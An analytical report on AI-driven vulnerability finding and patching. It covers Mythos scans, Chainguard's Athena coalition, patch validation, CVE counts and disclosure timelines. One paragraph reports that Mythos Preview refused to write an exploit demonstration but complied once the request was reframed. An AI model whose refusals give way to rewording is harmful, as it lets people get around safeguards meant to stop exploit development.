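The other study is closer to Athena's situation. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Northwestern University researchers had AI agents patch 112 real bugs from 84 projects. The researchers withheld the tests that the maintainers had written for each official fix. The newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash were wrong by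 the maintainers' standard, or at least different from what they wanted. In one case, an agent's correct fix failed only because its own test file clashed with the maintainers'.

### Which of these mistakes would Athena catch?

Athena would reject any patch that leaves the original exploit working, because step 5 tests for that. But most bad patches may block the original exploit and still leave another route to the same flaw. Of the 1Password patches, 86% blocked the supplied exploit, yet about half left some way in, which suggests that many of the failures came from other routes. This inference is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of patches. As with the print page in the veterinary clinic example, an exploit test written for one route won't find the others.

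Fragile patches would also tend to pass the exploit test. In the Spring AI case, both models often filtered certain characters out of the user's input, when the right fix was to replace the unsafe component that processed it. Such a filter blocks the input used in the test, so Athena would reject the patch only if the judges recognized that the unsafe component was still there.

The project's test suite should catch many patches that break something else, provided it covers the broken feature. But in the Northwestern study, a bad patch for a PHP bug passed PHP's existing tests, according to Pogorelec. The patch raised an error whenever the input looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Only the test that the maintainers wrote for their own fix distinguished it from a patch that fixed the faulty logic. No such test exists yet for an unpatched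 zero-day, so the bad patch would have passed both of Athena's automatic tests.

Flaws introduced by a patch are even harder to catch. The exploit test checks for the old flaw, and the developers wrote the test suite before the patch existed. Scanning the patched package again with a strong model would help. Chainguard wants the next scan to be quiet, which suggests it may do this, but the August post doesn't list a new scan among the conditions for shipping. The 1Password graders' record on the Linux bug isn't encouraging for AI judges in general. Athena's judges have no answer key, so a faulty key can't mislead them in the same way, but they also have less information to judge by.

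In other respects Athena starts from a better position. It works from findings that somebody has already checked, and an agent that badly misunderstands the cause of a flaw will struggle to write a working exploit test. Failed attempts are also cheap. The average attempt in the 1Password study cost between two and three dollars, including the automatic grading, so a company could discard three patches out of four and still have a cheap fix. A hospital needs to know how many bad patches survive the checks. Northwestern's one in three is probably the nearest published estimate. Athena should do better because it adds the judges and a second run of the test suite, but the public evidence doesn't show how much better. Repeated attempts also add a risk, because the more patches the agents submit to the same checks, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by luck.

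When 1Password asked the AI companies for advice, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them instead of just reading them, and keeping experts on the code as the final reviewers for now. Chainguard follows the first recommendation closely but automates more of the final review, calling people in only when the system is unsure. It has an obvious reason to do so when there are thousands of findings, because judging a complex patch properly often takes as much understanding as writing one, as Mierczuk and colleagues argue in a passage that Wheeler quotes.

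When the maintainers release an official fix for a flaw that Chainguard has already patched, the company generally replaces its own patch with theirs. It then validates the package again, which is sensible because the first official fix for the Linux flaw had a bug.

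## How does the result compare with what Mythos has found elsewhere?

The dozen flaws Chainguard reported are roughly three times the average Mythos found per open source project in an earlier scan, but far fewer than it found in some other projects. Anthropic described that scan on 22 May 2026, almost four months before Chainguard's post. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, to scan more than 1,000 projects that together underpin much of the internet.

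The scan produced 23,019 findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these "candidates" as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. That is enough for a rough estimate:

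- 6,202 findings ÷ 1,000 projects ≈ 6.2 findings per project that the model rated high or critical.
- 6.2 × 0.624 ≈ 3.9, so reviewers would confirm about four per project at that severity.

Chainguard reported at least thirteen flaws, and they were of a worse kind. The "high or critical" rating includes many flaws that don't let an attacker run code. Anthropic's main example is a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that would have let an attacker forge a certificate and convincingly impersonate a bank's website. That is very serious, but it wouldn't give the attacker control of the bank's server. At least seven of the flaws Chainguard reported were pre-auth RCEs, which let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. That is more than the average project's total number of serious flaws.

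The estimate assumes that the 4,450 serious-looking findings nobody had checked would be confirmed as serious at the same rate as the 1,752 that reviewers had checked. Anthropic makes the same assumption when it projects nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws. If the reviewers started with the most convincing findings, the true average is lower.

Maintainers may also be harder to convince than security firms. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that its "true positives" include flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a September analysis for the security company VulnCheck, provides some evidence. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, or about 56% of Claude's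 share. Using that 56% instead of the security firms' 62.4% lowers the average from 3.9 to about 3.5 per project, which hardly changes the comparison.

### Why the average is a poor guide

An average of four serious flaws per project would be a good guide if most projects had between two and six, but less so if some had many more. If a hundred projects had 25 each, for example, they would account for 2,500 of the nearly 3,900 flaws, and the other 900 or so projects would average fewer than two. Thirteen would still be a lot, but a hundred projects in Anthropic's scan would have had more.

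Anthropic's update gives only totals, so it doesn't show which picture is right. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects by 22 May, or fewer than six per project. That average isn't much help either, because most findings were still waiting for review, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its reports without any review, at the maintainers' request. The other 700 or more projects may have had no flaws or may have been further back in the queue.

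A dozen serious flaws seems fairly normal by Athena's own figures, though the speed of the six-hour run and its share of pre-auth RCEs stand out. In the post that The Hacker News republished, Chainguard counts more than 40,000 findings in more than 500 projects, with 42% rated critical or high. That is about 34 serious findings per project, or 17 if half were duplicates or mistakes. However, these findings came from many organizations over about three months, and the average leaves out any project where nobody found anything.

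The two scans may also have differed in effort. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects in a few months, and may have spent two hours or two days on each, with one copy of the model or many. The more computing power Chainguard used on its one project, the less surprising its dozen flaws are. If Chainguard had a newer version of Mythos, that would probably have raised the count as well. Scanning an old version of the project could also have raised it, because old code contains flaws that the maintainers have since repaired, whereas Anthropic checks for existing fixes before it reports a flaw.

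Chainguard also chose which run to report, so Anthropic's most productive scans are a fairer comparison than the average scan. Anthropic hasn't published a ranking, but a few well-documented cases give some idea of the range.

### Firefox and Cloudflare

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

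In April, VulnCheck listed 22 Firefox flaws that became public on 24 February and that a team had found "using Claude from Anthropic". These are presumably the flaws found with Opus 4.6. Eleven of them have a CVSS score of 9.8, which is typical for a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely without logging in. They are not quite as dangerous as that score suggests, because an attack on a browser usually works only if the victim opens a malicious page, whereas an attacker can target a server directly. Still, a model weaker than Mythos had helped find eleven flaws with that score in one project nearly seven months before Chainguard's post.

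The model was not the only reason for the increase from 22 to 271. Mozilla's AI-assisted work on Firefox began in February, and pancake, the maintainer of radare2, describes the 271 fixes as roughly two months of work by over 100 developers. A team that size could check and repair far more findings than a small one, whatever model it used. Firefox is also an enormous program, so any model would have more to find in it.

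Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. In its own account from the same week, Cloudflare says it ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty repositories, each holding the code for all or part of a program. If all 400 serious bugs came from those repositories, the average is at most eight per repository, which is twice the average in Anthropic's scan and not very far below Chainguard's thirteen.

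### The 372 reports on radare2

In October, pancake signed radare2 up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, and about two weeks later received 372 reports, in which pancake spotted no false positives. That is almost thirty times Chainguard's total, also for one project. Gooding (2026) explains in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the service uses other Claude models as well as Mythos, so some of the reports may not have come from Mythos.

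The subtitle of pancake's post calls all 372 "critical vulnerabilities", which is probably an exaggeration. The one report header that pancake reproduces is rated "high". The reported flaws range from command execution to information leaks, crashes and memory exhaustion, and pancake had to prioritize them. People mostly use radare2 on their own computers to examine files, so an attacker would often have to get somebody to open a malicious file. Probably few of the 372 are pre-auth RCEs that threaten servers, so Chainguard's seven or more could easily be worse news for someone running a hospital's network.

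For years, pancake had searched the code with automatic testing tools, and early in 2026 had already fixed all the bugs found through early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's security program. The Anthropic scan still found hundreds more. This is some of the best evidence that Mythos finds flaws that other AI tools miss, but models improved a lot in the several months between the two searches, so the comparison isn't clean.

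The project's policy is to fix and disclose any known flaw within 24 hours, which one hobbyist can't do with 372 reports at once. NowSecure, pancake's employer, freed up a couple of weeks for the work, and pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days with the help of several AI models. The reports' proposed patches often needed reworking because some dealt only with the symptom and others left similar bugs in nearby code.

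Following up on one report could uncover another four bugs, and the 372 reports eventually grew into roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign. Chainguard's project might likewise contain more flaws than the dozen reported, especially if Mythos stopped because its six hours were up.

### A project where Mythos found little

Mythos's best-known disappointing result came from curl. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, but someone else with access ran the scan for him. The report, dated 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's security team spent a few hours reviewing them and accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false positives about behavior that curl's documentation already describes, and the team considered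 the fifth an ordinary bug.

The report also listed about twenty bugs that Mythos did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg thought those were well explained, with barely any false positives. But he had expected a much longer list of vulnerabilities and concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it was much better than the AI tools he had used before.

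Those earlier tools are a large part of the explanation. In the previous eight to ten months, AI scans had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and Stenberg estimates that a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities that received CVEs. So other AI tools had already found about as many vulnerabilities in curl as Chainguard reported in the project it scanned, though they took months and the flaws were probably less severe. Stenberg also expects any project that hasn't had such scans to have a huge number of flaws. If nobody had scanned Chainguard's project with AI before, finding a dozen flaws there would be a much less impressive result for Mythos, and it would suggest that other unscanned projects have many flaws too.

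However, many flaws remained in curl after Mythos examined it. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later release that fixed 18 flaws, four of medium and 14 of low severity, after a community effort that followed the single Mythos find. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, one of them significant enough that the project brought its release forward by a few weeks. The model's short list of findings in May was therefore weak evidence that few flaws remained.

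The method may have mattered too. According to the notes in the Mythos report, the curl scan consisted of reading the source code and rereading it to check each finding. The radare2 scan also ran the program to confirm each flaw. Running curl in the same way might have produced a longer list and fewer false positives.

Newer models have produced broadly similar results for curl. Besides the 19 OSS Scanner reports that the maintainers did not accept as vulnerabilities, VulnCheck counted six that they confirmed as low severity and nine that they had not yet assessed by early November.

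Anthropic's service reported a flaw for roughly every 2,700 lines of radare2, while the May scan of curl led to one accepted flaw in 178,000 lines. The rate for radare2 is more than sixty times higher, far more than the size of the two projects could explain. Different methods and dates and curl's stricter counting explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from how much checking each project had already been through. There are likely to be more cases like curl than the published accounts suggest, because few maintainers would write a post about a scan that found nothing.

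### Could another model have found the same flaws?

Cloudflare, one of the few organizations to have published a direct comparison, ran other leading models on its code with the same supporting software. Those models caught "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they tended to stop after describing a bug and explaining why it might matter. Mythos Preview could also combine several minor bugs into one serious attack, and it could write and run a demonstration to prove that a bug was real, trying again if the first attempt failed. Its reports contained fewer vague warnings, so Cloudflare's staff needed less time to decide what to do with them.

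If the same is true of the project in Chainguard's report, a weaker model might have noticed many of the same mistakes but reported them only as possible problems, without showing that an outsider could use them to run code. A company would then have had a dozen suspicions to investigate and might have given most of them low priority.

Cloudflare also noticed that Mythos Preview was inconsistent about which requests it refused. It once confirmed several serious memory bugs and then refused to write a demonstration, but agreed when somebody framed the request differently. Even identical requests could have different outcomes. So two runs on the same code may well produce different numbers of proven flaws, which is another reason not to conclude too much from one good run.

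The most careful sceptical review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), reached a similar conclusion from the public evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and came to a different verdict on each.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model at the time, was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because certain tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

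Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, because it had no good public test for that. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a test called CyberGym, on which AI models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But Epoch AI says CyberGym gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks it to make the program crash. Searching a large project without a hint is a different and presumably harder task.

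Epoch AI counted the new high and critical CVEs disclosed by 21 large organizations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It chose organizations such as Microsoft, Google, Linux and Mozilla to keep out unreliable submissions. The timing of the increase fits Mythos Preview very well, but greater spending could also explain it. Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small models that anyone can download could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. That evidence is limited, because recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large project.

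Overall, Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview might be as good at finding flaws as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were already very good. It thought the main improvement was fewer false positives and better judgment about which flaws matter. The severity ratings that Garrity published three months later cast some doubt on the claim about better judgment, but Claude may judge severity better than older models and still rate far too many flaws as high or critical.

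Chainguard's claim that most of the flaws were pre-auth RCEs depends on exploiting flaws, the skill where Mythos clearly improved, at least if Mythos produced the proof, while the claim that there were a dozen flaws depends on finding them. Testing whether it took Mythos to find them would require giving another strong model the same project, supporting software and budget. Chainguard could do this fairly cheaply, since it sells a product that relies on several leading models.

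Most of the evidence in the June review concerns Mythos Preview, but Chainguard may have used a newer model. Epoch AI expected its conclusions to hold for Mythos 5, which was only modestly better at exploiting flaws. The review predates Mythos 5.1, which came out in September.

### What the CVE counts show

VulnCheck was sceptical from the beginning. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws, the company searched the CVE catalogue for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 entries. Thirty-five were about flaws in Anthropic's own products and tools that connect to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators. Of those, 28 were in Firefox and nine in wolfSSL. Only one of the 40 was explicitly tied to Glasswing, a remote code execution flaw in the operating system FreeBSD.

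A count after eight days was bound to be low, because finders normally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the maintainers can prepare a fix. VulnCheck itself pointed out that many of Anthropic's findings were still under embargo. The early count was a fair response to a big claim with little public evidence, but it couldn't show that the claim was wrong.

By 9 November, VulnCheck's count had reached 442 CVEs, eleven times the April figure. This was about 0.5% of the CVEs published during the year, and VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. The low number of attacks is weak evidence that the flaws were unimportant, because Glasswing is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers discover them. But it does suggest that attackers won't necessarily use a flaw just because Mythos found it.

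Anthropic's own totals had also grown, to 37,966 findings, of which people had checked only a minority. Its claimed true positive rate had risen from about 91% to 94.2%. VulnCheck doubts this figure because of the many duplicates and because Anthropic had by then withdrawn 419 findings. The withdrawals are a reasonable cause for suspicion, but the duplicates are a weaker one, because a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that part of it is sound and part relies on an interpretation that the numbers don't support.

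Cornelißen also points out that outsiders can measure only the open source part of Glasswing. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software with Mythos and quietly repairs it, the flaw never appears in Anthropic's records. Chainguard's dozen flaws may also be missing from VulnCheck's count, because Chainguard ran the model itself and handles its own disclosures, so the eventual CVEs may well credit Chainguard without mentioning Anthropic.

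## What happens to the flaws before the public learns of them?

Most of the flaws the Athena coalition has found are still secret. It had more than 20,000 findings by mid-June 2026, but Chainguard published none until 28 September, when it released a first batch of about fifty. In the post that The Hacker News republished, Chainguard says the hard part is disclosing so many flaws responsibly, and that writing fixes was never the bottleneck.

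"Disclosing" a flaw can mean telling the maintainers privately or telling the public. Coopersmith pointed out in May that Anthropic uses the word in the private sense on its dashboard, so a flaw that Anthropic has "disclosed" may still be unknown to nearly everyone who runs the software.

### One flaw, five stages

Chainguard divides Athena's work into five stages: find, fix, shield, surface and disclose. In July, it illustrated them with a memory-corruption bug in a widely used parsing library, which reads data in some format, such as a calendar file, and turns it into something a program can work with. Memory corruption means that the program overwrites memory it shouldn't touch, which at worst lets an attacker run code. The library sits three levels down in other software. The veterinary clinic's booking program, for example, might use a calendar library, which uses a file-reading library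 built on the parser, which nobody at the clinic has heard of.

A member, perhaps a bank, submits the bug through an encrypted portal. Athena merges it with any duplicates, works out when the mistake entered the code, and looks for the same pattern elsewhere. Programmers copy each other's code, so one report can reveal the same flaw in several libraries.

Chainguard builds and tests a repaired version while the flaw is still secret. The maintainers keep changing their code during the embargo, so Athena keeps comparing its findings with the public project, according to Help Net Security. Otherwise, the fix might no longer fit the code by the time it is published.

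**Shield.** Security and network companies receive details of the bug so that they can block attacks on it. Each company first describes the software it cares about, the kinds of flaws it can stop and how much notice it needs, and Athena's software matches new flaws to those descriptions. For example, a network company might stop the malformed calendar files before they reach the clinic. A filter has to recognize the attack, and it protects only organizations whose traffic or computers the company can see, so Chainguard's claim that anyone who tries the exploit "hits a wall" sounds too confident. When Chainguard wrote this, the partner program had not yet had a full run.

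Chainguard publishes an OSV record, a machine-readable notice that lists the affected versions. Partners use it to warn customers who still run one of those versions.

In the disclosure stage, Athena gives the fix to Akrites, which takes it to the library's maintainers so they can add it to the official project.

The example isn't quite consistent. At the surface stage, Chainguard asks readers to assume that the newest version of the library is already safe, but at the disclose stage, Akrites brings the maintainers a fix they wouldn't need. If the newest version did have the bug, a public OSV record at the fourth stage would reveal to attackers which library to search before the maintainers had released a fix. The Athena page mentions a private OSV feed, which would avoid that problem. In practice, few flaws can go through all five stages in the published order.

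### Live flaws go to Akrites

Under a simpler rule on the same page, Akrites takes the fix to the maintainers if the newest version of a project has the flaw. If only older versions have it, Chainguard handles the disclosure and releases patch files to everyone on the same day.

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites in late June. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) explains that it has a shared security response team and one standard disclosure process. Without something like it, the maintainers of a popular library could hear about the same bug from a bank, a startup and two researchers, each with a different deadline and proposed fix. Akrites is supposed to give them a single contact. Chainguard argues that a neutral body has to do this job because everyone will inherit the fix, though Chainguard itself supplies Akrites with money and engineers.

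The most dangerous findings, the live pre-auth RCEs, go to Akrites under embargo. Most of the flaws from the six-hour run are pre-auth RCEs, so they would go there too if they are present in the project's newest version. Anthropic describes the industry's usual timetable for disclosure as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the patch if one arrives sooner. Counting from Chainguard's post of 15 September, the 90 days end on 14 December 2026. Silence about the project in early December is therefore normal and is not evidence for or against the claim.

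That date is only a guide. If the run took place in July, 90 days would have ended in October. Akrites may also use a different timetable, and Athena lets whoever submits a finding set its embargo. Chainguard presumably submitted the findings from the six-hour run.

If the RCEs affect only old versions, the rule leaves them with Chainguard, and it is hard to decide when to publish a patch. Users can avoid such a flaw by upgrading, but a public patch shows attackers what to look for on machines whose owners haven't upgraded. Waiting doesn't help those owners much either, because they don't know they have a reason to upgrade.

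### Why nobody announces a silent fix

Suppose that three years ago the parser's maintainers rewrote it to make it faster, and the rewrite happened to remove the bug. They never knew about the bug, so they announced nothing. The clinic's booking program still contains the old version. A bank uses the old version too, and finds the bug when it checks its own software with an AI model.

The bank can tell the maintainers, but they no longer keep a branch (a separate line of development) for a release that old, so they have nowhere to put a fix. They will tell the bank to upgrade. Chainguard thinks they are right, and it is hard to disagree, since volunteers who had to fix every version they had ever released would never finish.

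The CVE system misses the bug for a different reason. People normally file a CVE around the time a fix comes out, but this fix came out three years ago as part of another change. Without a CVE to match, the clinic's scanner doesn't flag the bug, so the clinic stays on the old version, especially if upgrading would break another part of the booking program.

Silent fixes can also happen when maintainers know about the flaw. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. According to the dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith's message, 88 of the 97 had a CVE or a GitHub advisory. Maintainers had released fixes for the other nine, about one in eleven, without publishing either.

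As part of its remedy, Chainguard puts a patch file, a short text file listing the lines to change, in a public repository under the project's original license. Anybody who can't upgrade yet can apply the patch and rebuild the software. Chainguard stresses that it isn't taking over these projects or starting rival versions of them. The clinic would never apply a patch file itself, but the company that supplies its booking program might.

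The other part is a public feed of OSV records. Each record lists every affected version, so a scanner that reads the feed can warn the clinic. But Chainguard says nearly all scanners look only at CVEs, and those scanners still can't warn the clinic.

This may be one reason Chainguard wanted the authority to issue CVE numbers, which it announced on 22 September, six days before the first batch. If that authority covers silently fixed flaws, Chainguard could assign them the CVE numbers they lack, and ordinary scanners would start to detect them. Maintainers might not welcome this, because each new CVE could bring questions from worried users about code the maintainers deleted years ago.

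### The first fifty

Every flaw in the first batch was a silent fix, and Chainguard picked low-stakes ones to find problems in the process before thousands more followed. It seems to have started on schedule, since the Athena page lists a post called "Athena's disclosures begin" under 28 September and now says that disclosures "have already begun". The only later update listed, from 5 November, is about a different subject, but Chainguard may have added patches or records since then without announcing another batch.

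In early July, Chainguard expected the first coordinated wave of fixes to start reaching maintainers that month. The public didn't see the first results until almost three months after that forecast. Some reports may still have gone to maintainers on time, since those reports are private.

The pre-auth RCEs from the six-hour run were almost certainly not in the batch, because Chainguard said none of the fifty were "the scary ones". One of the run's milder flaws could have been in it, if that flaw affected only old versions. No public advisory is known to come from the run, but Chainguard hasn't named the project, so an outsider couldn't tell if one did.

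Fifty is also only about one in 800 of Athena's findings. At fifty a month, Chainguard would need 35 years to get through just the flaws it counts as validated. It obviously intends to go faster, and silent fixes should be the easiest to speed up, because nobody has to wait for a maintainer.

### How to read Athena's totals

Chainguard has published these running totals:

| Date in 2026 | Findings | Rated critical or high | Patches | Projects |
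|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | over 20,000 | not given | over 2,000 | 500 |
| Early July | over 40,000 | 42% | not given | not given |
| 15 September | over 40,000 | 42% | over 2,000 | over 500 |

By November, the Athena page had a different kind of total, 21,175 "validated zero days".

The number of findings doubled in three weeks and then apparently stayed the same for ten. Intake may have slowed, but it seems more likely that Chainguard repeated old numbers in its September post. The 42% figure was also unchanged, and the patch count was the same as in June, although Chainguard had promised in July to produce more fixes. "More than 2,000" could mean 2,100 patches or 9,000. The table therefore can't show how fast Athena is working.

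Chainguard has been a little careless with its numbers elsewhere. Its July post gives the share of flaws in packages more than five years old as 7% in one place and 11% further down. Its press release the next day (Chainguard, 2026) uses 40,000 "findings" in the headline and 40,000 "vulnerabilities" in the text.

The 42% would mean about 16,800 critical or high findings. In Anthropic's scan of open source projects, Mythos Preview gave those ratings to only 27% of its findings. Athena's share may be higher because members send in their worst findings first, because the old versions they run contain worse flaws, or because the models they use overrate severity more. Maintainers have tended to rate flaws much lower than Claude does, so the true share is probably below 42%.

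One patch can repair several related flaws, and one flaw can need a separate patch for each old version, so 2,000 patches for 40,000 findings doesn't mean that Athena has fixed 5% of them. The number of patches also doesn't show how many are correct. Mierczuk and colleagues found that AI-written patches often closed only some of the routes to a flaw. Athena's tests should catch many of the bad patches, but Chainguard hasn't published an error rate.

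The validated flaws are about half of the findings only if Athena still had about 40,000 findings in November. If the number had grown to 80,000, the share would be about a quarter. Neither share would measure how often the models are right, because many of the remaining findings may not have been checked yet.

"Zero day" is also a strange label for some of these flaws. Chainguard says that a large share of Athena's findings are flaws that were already silently fixed, so users can repair them by installing the newest version. Either the 21,175 figure excludes all of these, which would make it more impressive, or Chainguard is using the term loosely. Loose usage seems more likely, since the figure appears on a page that invites companies to join.

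### The patch backlog

Anthropic's public ledger lists each reported flaw by an identifier and leaves out the project's name and the type of bug until the maintainers have fixed the flaw. Most of the 7,349 findings that VulnCheck says Anthropic has made "public" are therefore entries without those details.

The table combines the dashboard figures from May, Garrity's count from early September, and VulnCheck's count from the ledger as it stood on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covered the last count.

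| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 1,499 | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | not given | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | not given | 2 | 1,654 |

In the last two months of that period, the ledger gained 15 fixes, while the number of reports waiting for a fix grew by 2,770, or about 185 for every flaw fixed.

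The recorded number of fixes is certainly too low, though. Anthropic didn't update the ledger between 22 May and early September, and the jump from two duplicates to 1,654 suggests that its staff update it in bursts. pancake alone repaired about 200 flaws in radare2 after a scan in October, so hardly any of those repairs can be among the 15. Anthropic has said that it probably misses patches released without an advisory, since it has to search for them with Claude.

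Even if the true number of fixes were three times the recorded number, the backlog would still exceed 4,000 reports. In May, Anthropic could fairly reply that most of the 90-day window was still ahead. The window for the 1,596 flaws it had reported by then closed on 20 August at the latest. The 217 fixes recorded by November would cover less than 14% of those flaws, even if none of the fixes were for flaws reported later.

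Maintainers seem to deal with the worst reports first. In the May figures, Anthropic estimated that 530 of the 1,596 flaws were high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of those (14%), compared with 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Almost any maintainer should prioritize a report of a dozen flaws that are mostly pre-auth RCEs, so the project in Chainguard's post probably fared better than the backlog as a whole suggests.

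### Why maintainers are the limit

Companies can fix flaws quickly with the same kind of AI model when they own the code. In May, Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security, its scanning tool for companies, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than twenty times the 97 open source patches on Anthropic's dashboard at the time. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

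A volunteer who receives a report has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a vulnerability or intended behavior, and find a fix that doesn't break other people's programs. The project then has to release the fix and, preferably, publish an advisory. Even good reports don't help a project if they arrive much faster than it can handle them. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

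Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical bug at two weeks. The real average is probably longer, because Project Glasswing was little more than six weeks old when Anthropic gave that figure, and an average of completed patches leaves out bugs still waiting for one. At two weeks each, thirteen flaws would take one person half a year to fix one after another, though fixing related flaws together could be much faster.

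Athena sends maintainers a fix along with the report of a flaw. That saves them some work, but a careful maintainer still has to review the patch, which can take as long as writing it. Akrites can spare maintainers duplicate reports and negotiations over dates, but maintainers still have to judge whether the fix is right.

Anthropic's staff can't review findings fast enough, so the company has moved some of the checking onto the maintainers who use OSS Scanner. VulnCheck criticizes this shift, with some justification, since curl's maintainers declined to accept many reports as vulnerabilities. But projects have to ask for the service, and some maintainers would rather have an unchecked report now than a checked one in four months.

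### When no maintainer is left

Some projects have nobody to receive a report. Chainguard says many developers are unreachable, are burned out or have left their projects. It wrote in July that fixes for only about 6% of "one major program's findings" had made it into the original projects. Chainguard didn't name the program, but it may well have meant Glasswing, because Anthropic's May figures of 97 patches for 1,596 reports also come to 6%. If so, the figure was six weeks old when Chainguard cited it and came from early in the 90-day window.

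Chainguard estimates that coordinated disclosure, done well, might reach half of the projects at best. If that held for the 500 or so projects in Athena, about 250 would need some other solution. Chainguard sells repaired builds of open source software, so it benefits if people believe this estimate. But the estimate could be right, because so many libraries depend on one or two volunteers.

According to Chainguard, Akrites promised in its founding open letter to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages without a maintainer. Akrites would look after the package, release a coordinated fix for the current version and handle disclosures until a real maintainer returns. In July, Athena was still helping to set this up. In September, Chainguard said it also had its own plans for projects that nobody maintains anymore.

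The promise covers critical packages, so somebody has to decide which ones count, and an obscure parser three levels down is easy to overlook. Somebody also has to decide when a silent maintainer has gone for good. A volunteer who returns from two months of parental leave may be unhappy to find a foundation running the project. If Akrites can't publish under the package's original name, existing users won't get the repaired version through their normal updates. They would have to hear about it and switch by hand, and the clinic doesn't know it has the package.

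## Who learns of the flaws first, and is it safe to pool them?

Athena's members can install repaired software a month before the public hears that anything was wrong with it. Chainguard offers them private builds of each affected project for 30 days before disclosure. Together with the company's July update on Athena, that gives roughly this order of access:

| Who | What they get | When |
|---|---|---|
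| The organization that found the flaw | The original finding, perhaps with a working exploit | At once |
| Chainguard | The finding, to which it adds the flaw's history and any copies elsewhere | On submission |
| Security and network partners | Technical details of flaws they can block | Before disclosure, with the notice they asked for |
| Coalition members | Anonymized summaries and repaired builds | Builds 30 days before disclosure |
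| Maintainers | The flaw and a proposed fix, through Akrites | Before disclosure, if the newest version has the flaw |
| Customers of Chainguard Libraries | The members' patches | On disclosure day |
| Everyone else | A patch file or the maintainers' new release | On disclosure day or later |

Maintainers learn of the flaws surprisingly late. In July, Chainguard said that it hands flaws to Akrites, the Linux Foundation's shared reporting process, in the last stage, after Chainguard has built the fix and partners have started blocking attacks. Some of these steps overlap, but a volunteer could still hear about a flaw in their own code after a few dozen companies have. Members who install the early build then run a fix that nobody upstream has reviewed.

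If Chainguard is following its usual order for the flaws from the six-hour run, with a 90-day embargo that began on 15 September, members will have had repaired builds since about mid-November. They may already know which project it was, because a repaired build isn't much use without the project's name.

### Why tell anyone early?

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Chainguard reports in *Summer of Clearinghouses*, a July post about the sudden popularity of shared pools of secret flaws, that its own experiments turned a public advisory into a working exploit in under an hour. Hardly anyone can install a fix that fast. Chainguard concludes that as many people as possible should already be protected when a flaw is disclosed. It can't warn everybody beforehand, because that would disclose the flaw, so it warns organizations that it can vet and hold to an embargo.

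The rural water plant benefits only indirectly. Its one IT employee won't fix anything within the hour, but if the plant's traffic passes through Cloudflare or Akamai, that company can block the attack without the plant's help. This should work against many pre-auth RCEs, because the attack arrives as a network request that a filter can inspect. It won't work if the traffic is encrypted and the provider can't decrypt it.

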